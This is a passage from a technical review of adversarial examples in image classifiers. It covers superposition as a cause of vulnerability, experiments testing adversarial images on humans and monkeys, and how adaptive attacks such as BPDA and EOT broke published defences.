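An attacker is not limited to the combinations of features that occur in natural data. Suppose a layer stores five features in two dimensions, with their directions evenly spaced around a circle, 72° apart. Feature 1 overlaps with its two neighbours by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and with the two features on the far side by $\cos 144° \approx -0.81$. The attacker raises both neighbours by $\delta$, lowers both far features by $\delta$, and leaves feature 1 alone. Its readout still rises by

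$$2(0.309)\,\delta+2(0.809)\,\delta\approx 2.24\,\delta$$

If the five directions were at right angles, which would take five dimensions, the readout would not change at all.

An attacker who may also change feature 1 can do better. For a perturbation of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$, the best choice changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with feature 1, and the readout rises by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (v_1^\top v_i)^2}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2.5}\approx 1.58\,\varepsilon$$

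Without overlap, the rise would be only $\varepsilon$. The 2.5 under the root is also the number of features per dimension (five divided by two), and the two numbers are equal whenever the directions are spread evenly. This is a version of the arithmetic that Goodfellow's group used to explain adversarial examples in linear classifiers, with overlapping features in place of pixels. Wilkinson and Anley, in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, also found that unusual combinations of features can add up in the direction of a feature the attacker chose.

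### The first toy models and Casper's objections

The idea that superposition might explain adversarial examples comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The group, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features $x$ and then restore it:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. In one experiment, the network had two dimensions for five features of differing importance. When every feature was present in every input, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon, as in the example above.

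To test robustness, Elhage and colleagues allowed perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Gradient descent had trouble finding attacks because the output units were usually zero and passed back no gradient. They therefore calculated the best attack on each feature directly from $W$ and used the most damaging one. As the features became rarer and superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not help, because superposition is the best solution for such a network even with unlimited data.

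The close match is partly due to geometry. For evenly spread features, the square of the best attack's effect on a readout equals the number of features per dimension, apart from the effects of ReLU and $b$. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works in a network where one would expect it to, but does not show how common it is elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they were "hesitant to speculate" about that, but pointed out that superposition would predict several known facts. Robust networks would be less accurate, because they would have to give up features, and easier to interpret, because fewer features would overlap. Attacks would transfer if the training data largely determined how the features were arranged.

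Stephen Casper, who had used attacks to find faults in networks, argued that the evidence better supports the feature account. He first objected that the experiment shows only a correlation. A network that has to learn more features may be easier to attack simply because the attacker has more useful features to exploit. One reader replied that in this toy model, a change to one input feature can affect the outputs for other features only through superposition. This answers the objection for the toy model, but in an image classifier the number of features and the amount of superposition are likely to rise together.

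Casper also criticised the measure of features per dimension, which sums the squared entries of $W$ and divides by the number of dimensions. In many classifiers, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple this measure without changing any prediction. Another reader pointed out that the toy network uses the same matrix to compress its input and to restore it, so doubling $W$ would ruin the output. Casper accepted this. Elhage and colleagues also had a second, per-feature measure that does not depend on scale and broadly agrees with the first. The objection still matters for other networks, where researchers need a different measure.

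Casper considered his last objection the most important. If narrow layers have more superposition, deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. The reply was that two networks with the same features and the same total number of units should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. Casper answered that a narrow layer must pack more information into each unit. That is true only if each narrow layer holds as much information as a wide one, but a deep network can spread its features over more layers. The comparison is weak evidence for either side because depth also changes many other things about a network.

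### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task that addresses confounding more directly. Each input contains several numbers for every class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest total. After an attack, the researchers could recompute the totals to see whether the correct class had changed, which nobody can do exactly for a photograph. The network had two linear layers. The first, $W_e$, compressed the input to $m$ numbers, and the second used them to calculate a score for each of $k$ classes, with weights $w_c$ for class $c$.

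They proved that the best perturbation of a given Euclidean length for turning class $s$ into class $t$ is

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$$

A perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap between the two scores by $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. For a perturbation of a given length, this change is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_t-w_s)$. In the trained networks, $W_e$ mapped the inputs for class $i$ to nearly the same direction as $w_i$, so the attack changes those inputs in proportion to $w_i^\top(w_t-w_s)$. The attack therefore changes only the inputs for $s$ and $t$ if all the class directions are at right angles, but it also changes inputs for unrelated classes if the directions overlap.

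PGD found perturbations close to this prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and random directions average 0, the agreement was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. But this agreement does not show that superposition is responsible. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the gap between the scores, and PGD follows gradients, so the two should agree with or without overlap.

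In a better test, Stevinson and colleagues removed the overlap by giving the network as many dimensions as classes. None of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any size they tried, because any change big enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct answer. Having many classes was therefore not enough to make the network vulnerable, contrary to what Casper's first objection would suggest. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change its inputs.

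The same task offers an explanation of why attacks transfer. The researchers trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions from different random starting weights, and varied which inputs tended to appear together:

| Pattern in the training data | Feature arrangement across networks | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs independent | Varied widely | 5% |
| Inputs linked in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
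| Neighbouring classes around a circle appear together | Nearly identical | 98% |

A second proof shows that rotating all the feature directions together leaves the best attacks unchanged, so for attacks to transfer, two networks need to share only the angles between their features. This adds to Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that attacks transfer because networks learn the same brittle patterns. Here, networks trained on equally informative inputs shared attacks only when the data led them to arrange their features alike.

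Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples. The toy model of Tsipras and colleagues, which adds up 100 weak components, illustrates why it is not necessary. The definition Stevinson's group uses requires features in superposition to remain approximately recoverable. Adding up the 100 components doesn't meet that requirement, because nobody can recover them from their total.

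The group then tested vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and three other sets of photographs, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For an attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they used $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$ to predict how the score of every other class $c$ would change. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured changes fell from 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer to 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

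These correlations are weaker evidence about the cause of the attacks than the results from the artificial task. The score for class $c$ is $w_c^\top h$, so any attack that moves $h$ along $w_t-w_s$ will change the other scores by the predicted amounts, whether or not the overlap helped it succeed. With only two dimensions, $h$ can hardly move in any other way. Attacks also succeeded on the networks with ten dimensions for ten classes, although having one dimension per feature had eliminated adversarial examples in the artificial task. Overlap between the class directions in the last layer is therefore unlikely to be the main cause in those networks. Features in earlier layers may overlap too, but Stevinson and colleagues mainly studied the last layer, where the features have known labels.

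Weight decay, an ordinary training technique that penalizes large weights, can have much the same effect as a narrow layer. As the researchers made it stronger, the number of dimensions that the CIFAR-10 transformers effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So even a layer with hundreds of units may not give the classes much room.

### What adversarial training does to superposition

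If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. Elhage and colleagues briefly tested this in their toy model and found that it did, but they needed attacks with 80% of the input's norm to remove superposition completely. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the prediction more thoroughly and argued that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

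Their toy models compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models, varying how often the average feature was present from 10% to 100% of the time. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. They then trained a second set in which half the loss came from attacked inputs. When features appeared equally often, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension and were more robust than the ordinary ones. Both models in each pair learned from the same underlying data, whereas in the first set, changing how often features appeared also changed the test inputs. In one pair they examined closely, features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

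Adversarially trained models were often more robust than ordinary models with the same number of features per dimension, so the amount of superposition did not fully explain robustness. Gorton and Lewis suggested that how the features are arranged matters as well as how many there are, which fits Stevinson's finding that attacks depend on the angles between features.

Nobody knows the true features of real networks, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on four stages of ResNet18 models. Other researchers had adversarially trained these models on ImageNet at different strengths. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders had lower reconstruction error on more robust models. Gorton and Lewis took this as a sign of less superposition, since a network with more overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct. They said they could think of no other explanation.

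Lower reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder may mean a simpler representation and not necessarily less interference. If a network's activations vary mainly in a few directions, the autoencoder can reconstruct them more easily, even if the features overlap just as much. Elimadi found signs of this in the adversarially trained copy of GPT-2 Small. Its reconstruction error was 2.65% lower than the ordinary copy's, and across his models, stronger adversarial training also concentrated more of the variation in the leading directions.

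Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that were active on ordinary and attacked images. Their first version exaggerated the difference because of a plotting error. The averages in the revised version are:

| Part of ResNet18 | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
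| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as usual in the last stage, as expected if interference builds up from layer to layer. FGSM activated only 2% more than usual there. Since FGSM also fools ordinary networks, an attack does not seem to need a large increase in active features to succeed. The PGD figure is also hard to interpret, because an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct any activations unlike those it was trained on.

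A few months later, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but measured how the total activation is divided among the features. If feature $i$ accounts for a share $p_i$ of the total, the number of effective features is

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

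and superposition is $F$ divided by the number of units in the layer. Four equally active features count as four. If one of them accounts for 70% of the activation and the others for 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In toy models where the researchers could check the answer, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

In small networks trained on simple images, adversarial training raised or lowered the number of effective features depending on the task and the size of the network. The number as much as doubled with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features while the deep layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggested that a network with spare capacity becomes robust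 by adding features, and one without it has to drop some.

This is strong evidence against the simple prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but weaker evidence against superposition as a cause of adversarial examples. The measure counts features without accounting for the angles between them. As the example with four features shows, $F$ also rises when a network spreads its activation more evenly, even if the overlaps stay the same. Bereska and colleagues cautioned that their counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are suitable only for comparisons. Their result may also be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's, whose networks had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes and so had less spare capacity.

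When superposition falls, it may be because the network has stopped using brittle features. Elimadi tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), using a toy model the same size as Gorton and Lewis's. He multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 to represent robust features, and the other 70 by 0.2 to represent non-robust ones. At all four levels of sparsity he tested, from 0.78 to 0.90, the adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, the ordinary model kept all 100 features.

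The perfect match is largely due to the numbers chosen. The attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, which, with features this uneven, is roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could have. A model under attack could therefore learn almost nothing from such a feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds only about a nine-hundredth as much to the error as ignoring a strong one. Non-robust features in photographs are different, because a network loses accuracy when it stops using them. Elimadi acknowledged that his features only approximate the ones in image classifiers.

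His explanation still affects how to interpret the other experiments. If adversarial training works by removing brittle features, superposition will fall because fewer features remain. The fall would be a side effect of robustness, not its cause. Gorton and Lewis found that robust training can reduce superposition, but that alone does not establish that reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

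### What remains untested in real networks

The most useful experiment would be to reduce the overlap between a real network's features, keep its size and accuracy the same, and see whether it becomes harder to attack. Gorton and Lewis could not do this because they had no way to control superposition in a real model. Stevinson's experiment with narrow layers comes closest, but the layer's width also affected accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 was 58.7% with two dimensions and 89.3% with ten. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Arora et al., 2026), a survey published in September, treats it as an open question whether reducing overlap at a fixed capacity can improve robustness while preserving performance. Bereska and colleagues suggest trying network designs that limit superposition.

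It is also unclear how superposition fits with the next-class experiment, in which a network learned to recognise real photographs from perturbations alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. In the pentagon example, for instance, the best attack on feature 1 raises feature 1 more than its neighbours, so a new network could learn about feature 1 from it. But feature 1 accounts for only 40% of the perturbation's squared length, and that share shrinks as more features share each dimension. Running the next-class experiment on a toy model with known features would show whether the remaining signal is enough to learn from.

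The two explanations also differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. If overlap is the main problem, a wide enough network could keep all its features, separate them, and become robust without losing accuracy on unaltered images. If the main problem is that the features are brittle, more width would not help, because the network would still have to ignore patterns that predict the label. Testing this would require checking that the wider network had separated its features, since it might use the extra width to store more of them.

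## Comparisons between machine vision and human vision

Neuroscientists use image-recognition networks as models of the visual system because activity inside a network can predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to a picture. Adversarial examples seem to be evidence against such models, since a perturbation that changes a network's answer usually has no obvious effect on people. Researchers tested this by showing adversarial images to people and monkeys. They found that perturbations computed from ordinary networks influence people slightly, and that those computed from robust networks can make people see a different object. But robust networks still categorise many images differently from people.

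### Brief glimpses and forced choices

Nobody can calculate the gradients of a human visual system, so Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer. They computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once and tested whether they also fooled people. They added a layer to the front of each network to blur the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. People could see the changes but could still name the object if they had time to look.

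The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation altered the pixels just as much, but it changed two test networks' classifications on fewer than 1.5% of images.

Among people who judged cats and dogs, 22 of 35 were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the flipped one, as were 16 of 24 who judged spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, people might have to call an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" either a cat or a dog. All three groups chose the class the perturbation targeted more than half the time, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

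Researchers also asked people to guess what label a machine would give an image. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could anticipate machines' answers, even for images that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers disputed this in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020). They found that people often made educated guesses from colour and other superficial cues, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement with the machines fell almost to chance.

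In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller perturbations and let people look for as long as they liked. They first described an experiment that matched the 2018 study in design and participant numbers, and in which the real perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points more than the flipped ones. When a separate group judged cats and dogs without a time limit, the error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations covering useful parts of the picture.

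In the most careful of the new experiments, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph. For example, one version of an omelette picture might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others, so they could not succeed just by picking the more distorted image. With changes of only two brightness steps, they chose the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about 52% of the time. A network that was not used to design the perturbations chose that version 85.3% of the time.

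The 52% preference was tiny but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. People therefore seem to respond weakly to some of the signals that largely determine a network's answer. These signals may not all be the invisible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. People found perturbations from a transformer more convincing than those from a convolutional network, and the transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely.

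### Images that a network treats as the same

Adversarial examples expose changes that a network responds to and people ignore, but a network can also ignore changes that people would notice. Colour scientists call two physically different lights metamers if they look identical to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks, which are different inputs that a network treats as the same.

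Like Engstrom's group, Feather and colleagues adjusted an image until it produced nearly the same activations in a network as a natural photograph, making it a "metamer" of that photograph. They always started from random noise and matched many different stages of a network, not just the second-to-last layer. Because every later stage depends only on the matched one, the network should also give both images the same label. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if the labels matched and the activations were far more similar than those of two random photographs. Engstrom's group had relied on sample pictures, but Feather and colleagues measured whether about 20 people per experiment could assign the images to one of 16 categories.

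Metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary networks closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell at later stages and ended near the one in 16 expected from guessing, although the networks recognised the metamers as well as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture gave similar results. Networks that recognise spoken words showed the same pattern.

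Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. This improvement was not guaranteed, because adversarial training penalises a network for being too sensitive, not for ignoring things that matter to people. People still recognised the late-stage metamers of every robust network less often than natural photographs.

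More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained image networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognisability was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version reduced the distortions that arise when a network shrinks an image, while the other began with filters modelled on the visual cortex.

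When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Much of what an ordinary network ignores is therefore a quirk of that network, like the perturbations in Nakkiran's experiment that fooled only the network they were designed for. Adversarial training seems to remove some of these quirks.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to design images for people. They ran PGD against versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, and allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 30. A perturbation of length 30, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture, changes each pixel value by about 20 brightness steps, or five times the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. This is still small compared with the typical distance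 between two ImageNet photographs, about 130. Random noise of length 30 does not stop people from recognising objects.

People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. When the perturbations came from a robust network, about 90% of answers did not match the original animal. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph from the target category. Results changed little when the images were shown for anywhere from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

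These images, like the altered CIFAR-10 pictures that Bartoldson's group classed as invalid, are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They are useful to vision science because the network predicted which small changes would make people see one animal as another. They also show that Euclidean length is a poor measure of what people notice, since two perturbations of equal length can have completely different effects.

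The match with people was incomplete, since people needed perturbations about twice as large as a second robust network did to make as many errors. This may be partly because the attack followed a network's gradients rather than a person's. Adversarial training with perturbations of length 3 produced more effective images than training with length 1, but raising the length to 10 made the images slightly less effective. Images made with networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations were much less effective at steering people towards a chosen category.

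### Attacks on neurons in monkeys

Researchers can attack individual neurons more directly in monkeys, whose visual system resembles ours. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. Each site picks up the activity of a few nearby neurons. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is how much that response normally varies between photographs, the site's sensitivity is

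$$\tilde s_i(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x+\delta)-r_i(x)\big|\Big]$$

To search for the maximum, Guo and colleagues trained a robust network to predict the recording sites' responses and ran projected gradient descent (PGD) against it. They showed the monkey the resulting images, used the recordings to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold.

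Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive to attacks as the IT sites, while units in two robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The real gap between the robust networks and the sites must be larger, because the attacks on the monkey relied on an imperfect model of its neurons. These results do not show that robust networks recognise objects more reliably than monkeys, because a monkey can combine signals from many neurons, so its judgement may stay stable when an attack changes the response of one site.

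The attacks also challenged the idea that such neurons detect particular objects. A perturbation of length about 4 made a site respond as strongly to pictures from its least preferred category as to pictures from its most preferred one. At a length of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most preferred category. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the most preferred category.

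In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control some neurons without disturbing their neighbours. On the first day of each experiment, they fitted a network to the responses of about ten sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Overnight, they used the network to design a perturbation for each photograph in a new set, and on the second day they showed the monkey the perturbed photographs. One site normally responded to the photographs with 54 to 294 spikes per second, and the nearly imperceptible perturbations raised its average to 514.

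Across four experiments in three monkeys, the typical shift in the intended direction was 2.7 times the normal variation and about 2.5 times the size of the unwanted changes. The network predicted which directions would be easiest to control but overestimated the size of the effects. Gaziv and colleagues used one leading model, so their results do not show how much adversarial training contributed.

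Prince, Lo and colleagues (2025), a group at Harvard, proposed judging models by how well they can set a neuron's activity to chosen levels, because scores for predicting responses to ordinary pictures no longer separated the best models. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, they compared an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 that predicted responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex equally well. Images generated with the robust network gave far stronger control, moving the neurons' firing predictably from one level to the next. These images strengthened contours such as the curves of a face, while the ordinary network's images mostly altered textures such as fur. The group later extended the test to five monkeys and ten networks, and adversarially trained networks again gave the most consistent control. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026)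 wrote in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that a model can predict responses well without being able to control them.

Robust networks sometimes predict neural responses more accurately than ordinary networks do. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports this for V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But Feather and colleagues found that standard brain-prediction scores were hardly related to whether people could recognise a network's metamers, which are images generated to produce the same responses in the network as a natural image. Using a model to control neurons is a more demanding test than predicting their responses, because the images are generated from the model and should fail if it is wrong about what drives a neuron.

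### Images that split robust classifiers

If robust networks had learned human categories, they should agree with people, and with each other, about what a clear picture shows. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with controversial stimuli, images made so that two classifiers confidently disagree, which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) had earlier used with MNIST and CIFAR-10. People tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one disagreed, but images made so that two robust networks disagreed were often unrecognisable.

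To get recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues searched among pictures that the image generator BigGAN could produce. For classifiers $f_1$ and $f_2$ and classes $A$ and $B$, they looked for an image $x$ that minimised

$$-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x)$$

Researchers used an evolutionary search to find images that one classifier confidently labelled as class $A$ and another confidently labelled as class $B$. The search adjusted the inputs to an image generator without using the classifiers' gradients. The researchers used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional and two based on transformers. With six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, they made 1,008 images.

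Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, choosing between the two classes with no time limit. Ten people judged every image. The table shows how often different predictors matched a person's choice:

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Aimed at that classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four classifiers | Aimed at other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
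| 17 more robust classifiers, average | All 1,008 | 67.3% |
| One other person, average | All 1,008 | 81.3% |

Agreement stayed near 50% for images aimed at a classifier, even when all ten people gave the same answer or a person felt certain. Reznik and colleagues point out that the method did not force any one classifier to score so low. When they simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

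However, the design forced the four scores to average about 50%, because two classifiers disagreed on each image and every human choice agreed with exactly one of them. Four classifiers that were all close to human would also have averaged 50% on the images they disagreed on. The chance-level scores therefore show only that none of the four was much more human-like than the others. The evidence of a mismatch with people comes from the search, which found confident disagreements for every combination of classifiers and classes, often on images that people found clear.

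The 17 additional classifiers give a better estimate of the gap because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. These classifiers agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. More robust classifiers did not agree with people more often. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the images exploited weaknesses in similar classifiers and nobody searched for images that people would disagree about.

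### Shared features, different categories

The experiments with people and monkeys show that robust networks use some of the same features as biological vision. To alter a picture of a dog so that people see a cat, a network only has to have learned some changes that make a picture more cat-like. A network that can do this may still classify controversial images differently from people, because those images often contain features of two classes and the network must weigh them as people do.

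Adversarial training explains part of this difference. It constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of each training photograph, so it does not directly determine the boundaries between categories for images farther away. BigGAN's images could lie well outside that distance. This also fits the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, but that further gains in robustness do not reliably improve recognition.

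The two groups also studied networks trained in different ways. Gaziv's group mainly used networks trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations and found $\ell_\infty$ training less effective for steering people, whereas Reznik's group tested only classifiers built for the $\ell_\infty$ benchmark. Networks trained under an $\ell_2$ bound might agree with people more often on controversial images. Generative classifiers might too. They learn what images of each class look like, not just how to tell the classes apart, and in the 2020 study they predicted people's choices on MNIST and CIFAR-10 better than the other networks did. Researchers don't yet know whether this holds for ImageNet.

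## How to test a defence against an attacker who knows it

Nearly all the robust networks in the experiments on features, image generation and vision came from adversarial training, one of the few defences that have survived serious testing. Most other defences looked strong only because researchers had tested them with unsuitable attacks. Between 2017 and 2020, three re-evaluations broke or weakened 30 of them. Researchers now expect anyone who proposes a defence to test it with an adaptive attack, designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works.

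### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can fail because no adversarial example exists within the allowed bound, or because the attack missed one. The measured accuracy is the same in both cases. One successful attack disproves a claim of robustness, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the claim covers every allowed perturbation.

Existing attacks are a poor test of a new defence. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that researchers had developed and tuned those attacks on older defences, so the attacks may work badly on a new one even if it is no safer. Someone who studies the new defence can change the attack's loss function or step size, or replace the whole method.

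The rule that testers must assume the attacker knows the defence comes from cryptography. Carlini and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to stay secret, because a key is easier to replace than a whole system. Security researchers call relying on a secret design "security through obscurity".

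A defence may still keep some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues require that the defender can replace them easily and that an attacker cannot work them out by querying the model. Random numbers drawn afresh for every image meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

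### Ten ways to detect an adversarial example

By 2017, some researchers were trying to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. A strong attack made six perform much worse than reported, even though the attacker did not know about the detector. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

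The most obvious kind of detector is a second network trained to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner attacked this kind by merging the two networks into one classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". If the original network gives class $i$ the score $Z_F(x)_i$, and the detector's score $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it flags an image, the merged classifier for $N$ ordinary classes is

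$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

$G$ gives a flagged image its highest score in the extra class. An attack that makes $G$ choose an ordinary but wrong class therefore fools both networks. On MNIST this attack succeeded every time, and the average perturbation length rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Another detector looked for unusual activity in the directions along which ordinary images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced the signal to the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always black in real images and which attacks tended to change slightly. On CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such border, the detector found no difference between real and adversarial images.

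The detector that held up best ran the network many times with random units switched off, and flagged an image if the predictions varied. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first attack, which used a merged classifier like the one above. They worked out that the merged function was hard to optimise, so they looked instead for perturbations that fooled several fixed versions of the network at once, and this succeeded 98% of the time. The perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large as before but were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only detector that was "not completely broken", but they would have greatly overestimated it if they had stopped after their first attack.

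### Gradients that lead nowhere

A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made their gradients useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

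For example, suppose a classifier takes a single number and answers "yes" when it is above 0.6. A defence rounds the number to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classification, so an input of 0.70 becomes 0.75 and the answer is "yes". The attacker wants the answer "no" and may change the input by up to 0.1.

The rounded value does not change when the input moves slightly, so its gradient is zero. With no gradient to follow, PGD stays at 0.70. Someone who relied on this attack would conclude that the defence works.

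An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The gradient is then 1, and moving against it by the full 0.1 takes the input to 0.60. The real defence rounds this to 0.50 and answers "no". It answers "no" to any input below 0.625, so it has only moved the boundary from 0.60 to 0.625, which makes this input slightly easier to attack.

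Athalye and colleagues called the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. If a defence applies a step $g$ that changes the image only a little before passing it to a classifier $f$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker runs the real defence to calculate the output and uses the approximation only for the gradient, because an attack on the approximation alone can stop too early. In the example, an input of 0.58 gets the answer "no". Without the rounding, raising it to 0.61 would change the answer to "yes", but the real defence rounds 0.61 to 0.50 and still answers "no". Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation for both calculations made some attacks many times less effective and others useless.

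Other defences add randomness. One resized each image by a random amount and padded it with a random border, so that a gradient calculated for one version was misleading for the next. The remedy is to average the gradient over many random versions $t$ of the image, a method known as Expectation over Transformation, or EOT:

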